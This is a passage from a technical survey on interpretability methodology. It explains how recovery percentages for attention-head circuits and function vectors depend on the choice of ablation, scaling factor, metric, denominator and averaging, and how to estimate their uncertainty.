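This difference had already affected how researchers judged algorithms for finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three such algorithms on this model and one other compiled model. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as correct, but the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and did not recover all of those edges. Miller and colleagues instead took the edges needed under resampling as correct, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

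So a set of prompts doesn't define a task completely. We also have to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task or part of the background. If we don't, our choice of replacement value will determine the answer. For capital cities, we similarly have to decide whether recognising that the prompt calls for a city is part of the task.

### Indirect object identification and the 87% figure

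The best-known recovery figure comes from the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. In the standard example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model must supply the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

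A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found three main groups of heads in GPT-2 small that correspond to these steps.

1. Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token. They pick up this signal and alter the queries of the name mover heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
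3. Three name mover heads, also at the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Of the other 16 heads, two previous token heads and four induction heads provide another way to detect the repeated name. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, and eight backup heads copy the right name if the main name movers fail.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find these heads. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each stage they replaced a head's contribution along one path with its value from an ABC prompt, a sentence with three unrelated names such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". ABC prompts have the same grammar as the originals but no repeated name, so they have no single right answer.

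They tested the finished circuit in isolation by replacing every other head's output with its average over ABC prompts. They did the same to the circuit's 26 heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. An average over the original prompts would have kept the information that some name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one. They averaged separately for each template, since the fifth word might be a verb in one template and a name in another.

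The mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. A simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, and no backup or negative heads, had a comparable score. The 87% is therefore evidence that the full circuit can do most of the task, but not that all 26 heads belong in it.

Miller and colleagues later repeated the test with small changes to the method.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, or edges, between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every edge among the 26 heads intact, including those outside the described circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the scores were much higher. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. This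 higher score is a worse match with the model, although this version of the test best fits the original description.

Resampling values from individual ABC prompts gave lower scores than using averages. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.

**All token positions.** Ablating at every position, without following the positions that the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the scores.

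Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven ABC prompts per template. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more prompts to the average. A plausible reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers, and a larger set averages them out.

The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on whether the researchers averaged the logit differences before or after dividing. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have had less confidence in their circuit, and might have included different edges, if they had used one of those combinations.

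Li and Janson found that the replacement value also affects how the hand-built circuit compares with circuits found by an algorithm. The algorithm searched for circuits whose output stays close to the full model's. With averages, resampling or paired prompts, it found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one and a loss 84% to 85% lower. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. They take this as evidence that the hand-built circuit contains the important components, and that the other replacement values made it look worse by inserting false information.

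### Multiplying the patched activation

Studies that restore a small set of heads often multiply each head's average output on informative prompts, Ā(c,t), by a factor α before patching it in. If α is greater than 1, the heads may contribute more than they ever do in normal operation.

A factor slightly above 1 can be reasonable, because averaging shortens a vector. The parts of a head's output that vary between prompts partly cancel out:

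mean squared length of the outputs = squared length of the average + variance

If variance makes up half of the outputs' mean squared length, the average output is about 30% shorter than a typical one, and scaling it by α = 1.41 restores the typical length. Scaling by much larger factors tests what the signal can do at an artificial strength.

A large scaling factor α can also compensate for heads missing from the set. Suppose 20 heads each add the same amount of the same task signal, and the researcher patches only five of them. With α = 4, those five add as much signal as all 20 normally do. The researcher may then recover the full effect of 20 heads and attribute it to five.

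Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their circuits, which detects whether a list in Python code is nested. Removing the final MLP block harmed performance, but rescaling one of the remaining activations prevented the harm. They warn that rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide what the model is doing, and they used it only after checking that the removed parts were redundant.

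Performance can fall if the factor is too large. Yang and colleagues patched heads that signal "Python" into a model that was completing JavaScript code. The model continued in JavaScript with a small factor, switched to Python 90% of the time with a moderate one, and only repeated the word "Python" when the factor was too large. A recovery fraction from a scaled patch is therefore hard to interpret without the factor, and it helps to also report the result for α = 1.

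Scaling is suited to testing whether prompts fail because the lexical task heads respond too weakly, which is one of the questions Yang and colleagues asked. They patched the heads' average output from successful prompts into failed ones, and scaling it up corrected some of the failures. A stronger signal can therefore make a failed prompt succeed, but this result doesn't measure how much of the model's ordinary performance comes from these heads.

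### Leaving the MLP blocks running

When a researcher restores or removes a head set, the candidate pool matters only for how they chose the set. Isolating the set also depends on the pool directly, because the researcher ablates the rest of the pool and leaves everything outside it running. If the pool contains only the head set, there is nothing to ablate, and faithfulness is 100% whatever the heads do.

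Wang and colleagues restricted their pool to attention heads, but they also tested the effect of knocking out MLP blocks. Knocking out the first layer's MLP block reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Knocking out any other single MLP block had little effect, but knocking out all the others together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, about −31% of its original value, with every attention head still in place.

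The model can therefore do without any one of the MLP blocks after the first, but not without all of them at once. If the pool had included the MLP blocks and the circuit had still contained only heads, the circuit's faithfulness would probably have been far below 87%.

Restoring a set of heads also leaves the MLP blocks running, but on a corrupted prompt. A high recovery fraction then means that the heads supplied the information the rest of the model was missing.

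### Which intervention suits which question

| Question | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|
| Can the heads' normal output tell the model which task to do? | Patch their average over the task's prompts into bare prompts, with α = 1 |
| Would a stronger signal repair failed prompts? | The same, over a range of factors |
| Does the model rely on the heads to identify the task? | Remove them, using an average over general text |
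| Do the heads carry a particular detail, such as which country is in the prompt? | Swap in values from a paired prompt that differs only in that detail |
| How much does performance depend on what the heads carry about individual prompts? | Remove them, using an optimised constant |
| Are the heads enough if the MLP blocks work normally? | Isolate them in a pool of attention heads |
| Are they enough on their own? | Isolate them in a pool that includes the MLP blocks |
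| Does one head act through another? | Intervene on the edge between them |

The description of the mechanism determines some of the choices. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is defined by edges and, if it specifies token positions, testing it at those positions. They recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it should only choose between names. An average over general text can also serve the first purpose, and is less likely to disrupt components that depend on a constant input.

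Often, neither averaging nor resampling over the same prompts is clearly the correct choice. An average may be a value that the head never produces, while a resampled value may favour a particular wrong answer. A researcher can run both and report both figures, and the gap between them indicates how much of the result depends on the method.

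## Turning model outputs into a percentage

An experiment produces model outputs under the floor, ceiling and intervention conditions. To turn them into one percentage, the researcher has to decide how to score an output, what to divide by, and whether to average over prompts before or after dividing, which alone can change the result from 86% to 383%.

### Scoring the outputs

Accuracy, which is what most people mean by performance, changes only when the model's top answer changes. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 4.8 logits, and patching each of ten heads adds 0.5 to the right one. The answer stays wrong until we patch the tenth head. Judging by accuracy alone, we might conclude that the first nine heads do nothing or that the tenth does everything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against accuracy when searching for heads. They consider it a good fit for testing a finished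 set of heads, since getting the question right is in some sense what we care about.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use two measures to score patches meant to make GPT-2 small give the wrong name in the Mary-and-John task. One, similar to accuracy, is the share of answers that flip. The other is the share of the original logit difference that the patch removes. A patch that removes 60% of the difference on every prompt scores 60% on the logit-based measure but 0% on the first, because the right name still has the higher logit. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit-based measure better reflects how well a patch works.

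A circuit can also score higher on a logit-based measure than on a measure of the model's written replies. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, isolated a circuit of 10,699 edges in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested whether the circuit could still refuse harmful requests. It preserved 71% of the gap between floor and ceiling on a logit-based refusal score taken at the end of the prompt, but only 30% of the gap in the share of requests refused when the model wrote out its replies.

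The probability of the right answer is continuous, so it can reflect changes too small to flip an answer. But how much it changes depends on its starting value. The table shows the effect of an intervention that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
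|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | +1.3 points | +1.99 | +2 |
| 50% | 88% | +38 points | +0.57 | +2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 points | +0.009 | +2 |

Log-probability works well for the first row, but it hardly changes once the model is nearly certain. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a large change in the logits but adds only 0.01 to the log-probability. The paper proposes using the log-odds instead, log(p / (1 − p)), which rise by exactly the amount added to the right answer's logit. Log-odds compare the right answer with all other tokens together, so unlike the logit difference, they also rise when a head promotes every name equally.

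Probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found this in an early comparison of these measures. They patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time into a corrupted prompt and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. For a harmful head, that meant lowering the right name's probability by 0.027. This probability was only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so a harmful head had to remove nearly all of it. One of the two known negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. With a corruption that replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both negative heads, though the logit difference still detected them.

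The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, but it can show recovery when an intervention has only damaged the model. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the corrupted prompt, which swaps the roles. If the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, an intervention that destroys the model's preference between the names changes the difference to 0. The recovery fraction is then (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 50%, although the model has recovered no information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda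 advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately to see whether the right answer has become more likely.

A researcher can report more than one measure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities. Logits show when a component pushes an answer below the average, which probabilities miss because the answer's probability is close to zero either way. Probabilities can be compared across models with different logit scales, and they distinguish a change in the answers from a shift in every token's logit.

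All these measures concern one or two answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where P(v) is the probability of token v in the clean run, Q(v) its probability in the other run, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. We can turn it into a recovery fraction by dividing the divergence under the intervention by the divergence at the floor and subtracting the result from 1. This fraction cannot exceed 100%, because making the right answer more likely than in the clean run also counts as a deviation. The drawback is that KL divergence responds equally to changes that have nothing to do with the task. If patching capital-city heads leaves "Tokyo" as likely as before but shifts probability from "the" to "a", the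 score gets worse.

### Choosing the denominator

Take the capital-city experiment from the beginning, in which the model answers 20% of bare prompts correctly, 80% of full prompts, and 50% of bare prompts with the head set patched in. Here are four ways to report that result:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 50 − 20 | 30 points |
| Share of failures fixed | 30 / (100 − 20) | 37.5% |
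| Share of the gap recovered | 30 / (80 − 20) | 50% |
| Share of ceiling performance | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |

Calculating the share of failures fixed from overall accuracy assumes that patching doesn't spoil any answers that were already right. If it spoils right answers on 10% of all prompts, it must have fixed wrong answers on 40% to reach the same accuracy, and the share of failures fixed is 50%. Calculating the share correctly requires the results for each prompt.

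The share of ceiling performance makes the result look best, partly because an intervention that does nothing would score 20 / 80 = 25%. The recovery fraction, which is the share of the gap recovered, gives that intervention 0%, but it still depends on the floor. On the task of naming an athlete's sport, the floor was 33% or 0%, depending on the replacement value. If the full model gets every answer right, a circuit with 66% accuracy recovers about half the gap with the 33% floor and 66% of it with the 0% floor.

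The researcher also chooses the ceiling. Full instructions might give an accuracy of 80% and ten worked examples 95%. The same patched accuracy of 50% is a recovery of 50% against the lower ceiling and 40% against the higher one. Readers can convert between all these figures if the researcher reports the floor, patched and ceiling accuracies as well as the percentage.

### Averaging before or after dividing

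With a continuous measure, each prompt has its own floor, ceiling and intervened score, so the researcher can compute one ratio from the averages or compute a ratio for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, the intervention leaves 3, 3 and 1, and the floor is zero:

ratio of averages = (3 + 3 + 1) / (4 + 4 + 0.1) = 86%

average of ratios = (3/4 + 3/4 + 1/0.1) / 3 = 383%

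The third prompt has a ratio of 1,000%, although the intervention changed its logit difference slightly less than it changed the others. The ratio of averages weights each prompt's ratio by its denominator, so this prompt has a weight of about 1%, compared with a third in the average of ratios.

Wang and colleagues calculated their circuit's 87% score as a ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues took the average of ratios instead, they got substantially higher percentages. Both conventions are in use. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, scales its scores by logit differences averaged over all prompts. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues average the ratios for individual prompts in models that process both images and text.

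Averaging ratios is less risky when the floor is far from the ceiling on every prompt. Nikankin and colleagues set the floor by overwriting every component with its value on a prompt that has a different answer. At this floor the model usually gives the other answer a higher logit, so the logit difference is negative and the denominator is large. If the floor in the example were −4 for all three prompts, the ratio of averages would be 95% and the average of ratios 99%. The two nearly agree, but the lower floor has also raised the ratio of averages from 86%.

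The denominator can also be negative. With the floor at zero, this happens in about 0.7% of the Mary-and-John sentences, where GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. If the full model's logit difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is −2,000%, even though the circuit gets the answer right and the full model doesn't.

An average can also hide large differences between prompts. When Miller and colleagues isolated the Mary-and-John circuit, the middle half of the prompts' scores (the interquartile range) spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average partly reflects very high and very low scores cancelling out.

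The extreme scores probably reflect small denominators more than the circuit's behavior. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Small denominators are less likely to explain the spread in the middle half of the scores, because the full model's average logit difference is 3.56 and most prompts should have a denominator well above zero. Miller and colleagues also found a large spread between prompts on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. They measured the probability of the right answer on that task without dividing it by anything, so small denominators can't be the cause there.

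The median of the ratios, 75% in the three-prompt example, is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. But the median doesn't show whether the intervention fails badly on some prompts. Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

### Recovery above 100% and below 0%

A recovery fraction above 100% means that performance under the intervention exceeds the ceiling, which can happen when a head set leaves out harmful heads. Suppose the helpful heads add 8 to the logit difference and the harmful heads subtract 4, so the full model's logit difference is 4. A set with all the helpful heads and no harmful ones recovers 200%, while a set with only half of the helpful heads recovers exactly 100% and so looks like a complete explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem and mention KL divergence as a proposed fix.

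Overshoot can also happen when a scaling factor makes the patched signal stronger than normal, or when there is random error in the floor or ceiling. A value slightly above 100% may be due to random error alone, particularly when the gap between the floor and ceiling is small.

If the formula subtracts a floor, a negative percentage means that the model performed worse after the intervention than at the floor. If the floor is zero and the measure is the logit difference, as in the 87% figure, it means that the circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. Both interpretations assume a positive denominator.

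Some researchers clip values above 100%, which can change the result a lot. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) studies physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. One problem is to find an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Each problem has four versions that differ only in the irrelevant detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers all four versions of the kinetic-energy problem correctly, but the log-probability of its answer is 1.03 lower with the largest floor area than with the smallest. The difference would be zero if the model ignored the floor area.

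They then ablated four attention heads in one layer, on 20 families for which the fall was large. Recovery here is the reduction in the fall divided by the original fall, so 1 means the model no longer responds to the detail. The mean recovery was 1.87, or 0.97 after they capped each family's recovery at 1.

A recovery of 0.97 suggests that the ablation almost exactly cancels the effect of the irrelevant detail, whereas a recovery of 1.87 means that the ablation reverses it. If the ablation turned the fall of 1.03 into a rise of 0.90, the recovery would be (1.03 + 0.90) / 1.03 = 1.87. The model would still respond to the floor area almost as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction. Small denominators are unlikely to explain why the recovery exceeds 1, because Mishra and colleagues chose families with large falls.

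Clipping can reverse a comparison. On ten other families with different kinds of irrelevant detail, the same ablation had a mean recovery of 2.18, higher than on the original 20, but a capped mean of 0.70, lower than on the original 20. The ablation overshot by a wide margin on some of these families and had little effect on others, including four of the five in which the detail was a change of units.

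Clipping also biases the mean downward, because it removes errors above the limit and keeps those below it. If the true recovery is 100% on every prompt and the measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 30 points, the clipped mean will be about 88%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu leave values above 100% unclipped and label them as overshoot. If the aim is to reproduce the model's normal behaviour, we can also report the average distance from 100%, which counts undershoot and overshoot equally.

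### The proportion mediated

Statisticians in psychology and medicine have long used a ratio of the same form. Mediation analysis asks how much of the effect of an exposure on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. For example, a course of therapy might reduce depression directly, or by leading patients to take antidepressants. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes how to split the total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, and a direct effect, which doesn't. The proportion mediated is

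indirect effect / total effect

In the capital-city experiment, the exposure is the change from a bare prompt to a full one, the mediator is the head set's output, and the outcome is accuracy. The total effect is C − B, the gap between floor and ceiling accuracy. Patching the heads' outputs into bare prompts changes the mediator but not the prompt, so I − B is an indirect effect. The recovery fraction divides this indirect effect by the total effect, which makes it a proportion mediated.

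The size of the indirect effect can depend on which prompt the researcher starts from. VanderWeele gives a linear model in which the exposure and the mediator interact:

Y = θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂m + θ₃am

where Y is the expected outcome, a is the exposure (0 for the bare prompt, 1 for the full one) and m is the mediator. This leaves out background variables. If the exposure changes the mediator by β₁, the indirect effect is β₁θ₂ on the bare prompt and β₁(θ₂ + θ₃) on the full prompt. Restoring the heads measures the indirect effect on the bare prompt, while replacing their outputs on the full prompt with bare-prompt values measures it on the full prompt. If θ₃ is not zero, the two proportions differ, and neither is wrong.

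Much of the mediation literature deals with hidden factors that affect both the mediator and the outcome, a problem that head interventions avoid. In a trial, researchers can assign therapy at random, but patients usually decide for themselves whether to take antidepressants, which are the mediator. VanderWeele describes data from such a trial in which a standard analysis made antidepressants appear to increase depression, almost certainly because the patients who took them were in more difficult circumstances. The estimated direct effect of therapy was therefore larger than the total effect, which would make the proportion mediated negative. An experimenter who patches a head sets its output directly, so no hidden factor can determine both that output and the model's answer.

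The mediation literature's warnings about the ratio itself do apply here. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier simulations by MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer in which the proportion mediated required a sample of about 500 to be unbiased. In the paper's own simulations, with samples of 10 to 1,000, the proportion was more biased and less stable than measures that divide the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome instead of the total effect.

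The instability is worst when the total effect is small. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* tests methods that use genetic variants as natural experiments. In its simulations, estimates of the proportion of the effect that was mediated were implausible when there was no true total effect, and had large standard deviations when the total effect was weak. The scoping review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* notes that the proportion can also be large when the effects are too small to matter. For example, if patching raises accuracy from 20% to 20.8% and the ceiling is 21%, it recovers 80% of a gap of only one percentage point.

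The proportion also loses its meaning when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. With an indirect effect of +30 points and a direct effect of −20, the total is +10 and the proportion mediated is 300%. In language models, heads that make the right answer less likely create this situation. The statistical software *manymome* computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

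Despite these problems, more than a third of the studies in the scoping review reported the measure, and 21 of them had fewer than 500 participants. The review recommends reporting only the indirect effect, with a confidence interval, when the proportion is unreliable. For attention heads, the equivalent is to report the gain in accuracy or logit difference without dividing it by the gap.

### How uncertain the percentage is

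The floor, the ceiling and the intervened score all come from a limited number of prompts, so each contains random error. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the recovery fraction R is approximately

SE(R) = √( Var(I) + (1 − R)² Var(B) + R² Var(C) ) / (C − B)

An accuracy p measured on n prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of R.

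Dividing by the gap magnifies the error. With 200 prompts in each condition:

| Floor | Intervention | Ceiling | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | ±13 points |
| 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% | ±73 points |

Both experiments yield a recovery of 50%, but the second has a margin of ±73 points, so it is compatible with anything from no recovery to full recovery. Reducing that margin to ±13 points would take about 6,100 prompts per condition. The ±73 figure is only a rough guide, because the 10-point gap between floor and ceiling has a margin of about 8 points. In about 1% of repetitions, the measured floor would equal or exceed the ceiling, and the recovery fraction would be undefined or have the wrong sign.

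Treating the conditions as independent usually overstates the uncertainty, because researchers tend to test the same items in all three. If Japan appears in the bare, patched and full conditions, an easy country raises all three scores and a hard one lowers them. The paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. List the items, such as 200 countries, each with its results in all three conditions.
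2. Draw 200 items at random from the list, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each item's three results together.
3. Compute the floor, the ceiling, the intervened score and the recovery fraction from this sample.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the recovery fractions. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

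Pairing can shrink the margin a lot. Suppose that patching never makes a right answer wrong, and that the full prompt succeeds on every item that the patched prompt gets right. In the first experiment, 120 of the 200 countries make up the gap, and patching fixes 60 of them, so the margin is about ±9 points instead of ±13. In the second, patching fixes 10 of the 20 countries in the gap, and the margin falls from ±73 points to about ±22. Real results won't fit these assumptions exactly, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

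A large gap between the intact and ablated scores can make the interval narrow even with few prompts. In one of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's experiments on 64 harmful requests, ablating a circuit lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.94 to −9.73. They then restored one number, the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, at every token of the prompt, which raised the log-odds to 4.10. The recovery is (4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73), or about 94%, with a 95% interval of 90.7% to 97.6%.

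The bootstrap should resample units that are independent of each other. Mishra and colleagues resample whole families of physics problems, because the four versions in a family are nearly identical. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu resample questions instead of individual responses. If an experiment uses five wordings for each of 40 countries, the bootstrap should resample countries, because resampling the 200 prompts separately would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

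To compare two head sets, we can compute the difference between their recovery fractions on each resample and take the interval of those differences. Mishra and colleagues use the same approach to compare two predictors of which physics problems will mislead the model. The predictors scored 0.760 and 0.727, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interval for the 0.033 difference was −0.074 to 0.141, which includes zero, so we can't tell which predictor is better.

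These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test items, not the uncertainty from choosing the heads, the scaling factor or the layer on a limited set of prompts. Mishra and colleagues note that 0.760 is the best result from 28 layers, and that its interval doesn't account for that selection. To include the choice of heads, a researcher has to resample the prompts used to select them, repeat the selection on each resample, and then measure recovery on a resample of the held-out prompts.

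## What restoring heads recovers across tasks and prompts

Restoring a set of heads has produced anything from no gain to higher accuracy than the model reaches with ten worked examples. Some of this variation comes from the tasks and models, and some from settings the researchers chose.

### Lexical task heads on 17 tasks

The 17 tasks that Yang and colleagues studied all have short answers. In eight tasks the answer is a fact, such as the maker of a product or the country of a landmark. In four it is a related word or word form (antonym, synonym, plural and past tense), in three a translation from English, and in two the next or previous item in a sequence. The study covers 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but the patching results on these tasks cover only eight of them, none with more than 30 billion parameters.

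For each task, they formed one head set from instructions and another from examples, and tested each set separately. They patched the set's average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:". The averages came from one of several wordings of the instruction, from prompts with examples, or from prompts for a related task, such as "The currency used in Japan is". The heads and the bare prompts stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the content of the patched activations.

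Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 73% overlap between the two head sets, because the same head could carry different signals for the two kinds of prompt. Averages from the related task did not have the same effect, although related tasks share many lexical task heads. A shared head can carry a different signal for each task. For example, (L16, H25) signals "cities" for capitals, but its output decodes to "companies" when the prompt asks for a product's maker.

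Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues plot the results for each task but give no table of values, and they don't name the tasks at either end of the range.

They also don't define the recovery percentage. Their baseline is the accuracy on bare prompts that the model gets wrong, which suggests a floor of 0%, but the ceiling could be 100% or the accuracy with a full prompt. If patching raises accuracy from 0% to 45% on a task where full prompts reach 50%, the recovery is 45% with the first ceiling and 90% with the second.

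They also don't state which scaling factor the percentages refer to, and the same heads might recover much less at normal strength. In one of their coding examples, patching the "Python" heads with a factor of 1 left the model writing JavaScript, while a factor of 6 made it write Python inside JavaScript comments.

A model can have lexical task heads without being trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which lack that training. The base versions had fewer lexical task heads for most tasks, but patching those heads had a comparable effect.

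### Failed prompts and two-step questions

When Yang and colleagues repaired failed prompts by strengthening the lexical task heads, they also recorded the outputs of the retrieval heads, which extract the answer. As they increased the scaling factor, the outputs of more retrieval heads decoded to the right answer, and each added more to that answer's logit. This supports their proposal that lexical task heads work by directing retrieval heads.

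Some lexical task heads can't work this way. For translation into French, the listed heads include (L31, H07), which is in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No attention head comes after it, so patching it can't direct a retrieval head. Its output decodes to "French", and amplifying it probably just makes the model more likely to answer with the word "French". A task with many such late heads could therefore show low recovery.

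Some prompts fail because they suggest a different task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the second answer could be a maker or a country. When the prompt continued with "Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with a misleading example like this activated fewer heads for the intended task, and did so more weakly, while the heads for the competing task responded more strongly. The researchers found the same pattern when the model had to pick the even number from a list. Accuracy was 94% with clear examples and 0% when the examples also fitted the rule "pick the first number". The researchers didn't intervene on the heads in these comparisons, so we can't conclude that the competing heads caused the errors.

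Three other tasks require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country a park is in. Yang and colleagues identified "country" heads and "capital" heads separately, then patched both sets into failed prompts. This recovered 12% to 50% of performance. We would expect lower figures even if the heads were just as important, because both steps have to succeed. If each step succeeded independently on 60% of prompts, the model would answer only 36% correctly.

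They read the 10% to 90% range as a sign that the model also represents tasks in other ways, such as function vectors. But low recovery could also come from the scaling factor, a poor choice of heads, or a model that doesn't know the answers. Research on function vectors has tested some of these possibilities directly.

### Function vectors from examples and instructions

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the function vector heads. Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at one layer, about a third of the way through the model, and tested it on six tasks. The table extends the earlier GPT-J calculation to shuffled examples and two larger models, again with a ceiling of 100%.

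| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX | No examples | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% |
| GPT-NeoX | Shuffled examples | 32.5% | 90.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% | 93% |

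Changing only the destination prompt raises GPT-J's figure from 55% to 85%, probably because the vector has less to supply when the prompt includes shuffled examples. Accuracy with the vector also varies by task. On 34 additional tasks, with no examples in the prompt, it was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B, about ten points lower than on the original six.

Selecting heads worked much better than using everything at a layer. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's average residual stream instead of the function vector, accuracy on prompts without examples rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%. The function vector also lost most of its effect when they added it in late layers, so its effect depends on later layers using it rather than simply on making the right answers more likely.

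The function vectors also worked on prompts formatted differently from those they came from. Across 20 other templates, adding the vectors raised mean accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, though accuracy varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. In ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym at most 2.7% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to between 46% and 68%, depending on the sentence.

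In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from instructions instead of examples. To score the heads, they used three uninformative counterparts to an instruction in place of shuffled examples: unrelated sequences of tokens, passages of real text, and instructions for other tasks. The vector from the top 20 heads raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

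The top-20 lists from instructions and from examples had only seven heads in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random lists of 20 out of 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance. Part of the mismatch could come from the different uninformative prompts, since the example list contains heads that help when the examples have wrong answers, while the instruction list contains heads that help when the instruction is irrelevant.

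If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one. It did in every model tested except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so at least part of the gain came from a stronger signal rather than new information.

### The same method in 36 models

Todd and colleagues worked with a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also tested task vectors, an earlier method that replaces the entire residual stream at one layer with its value from a prompt with examples, without selecting heads.

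For each model-task pair, they divided the accuracy at the best layer by the model's accuracy with five examples, without subtracting a floor. They first used settings close to the original ones, then searched over the number of heads (2 to 1,024) and a factor multiplying the vector (0.5 to 64). The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each share of five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
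|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, more than half of the pairs reached less than half the five-example accuracy. The search raised many of them above that mark, but about a quarter stayed below it.

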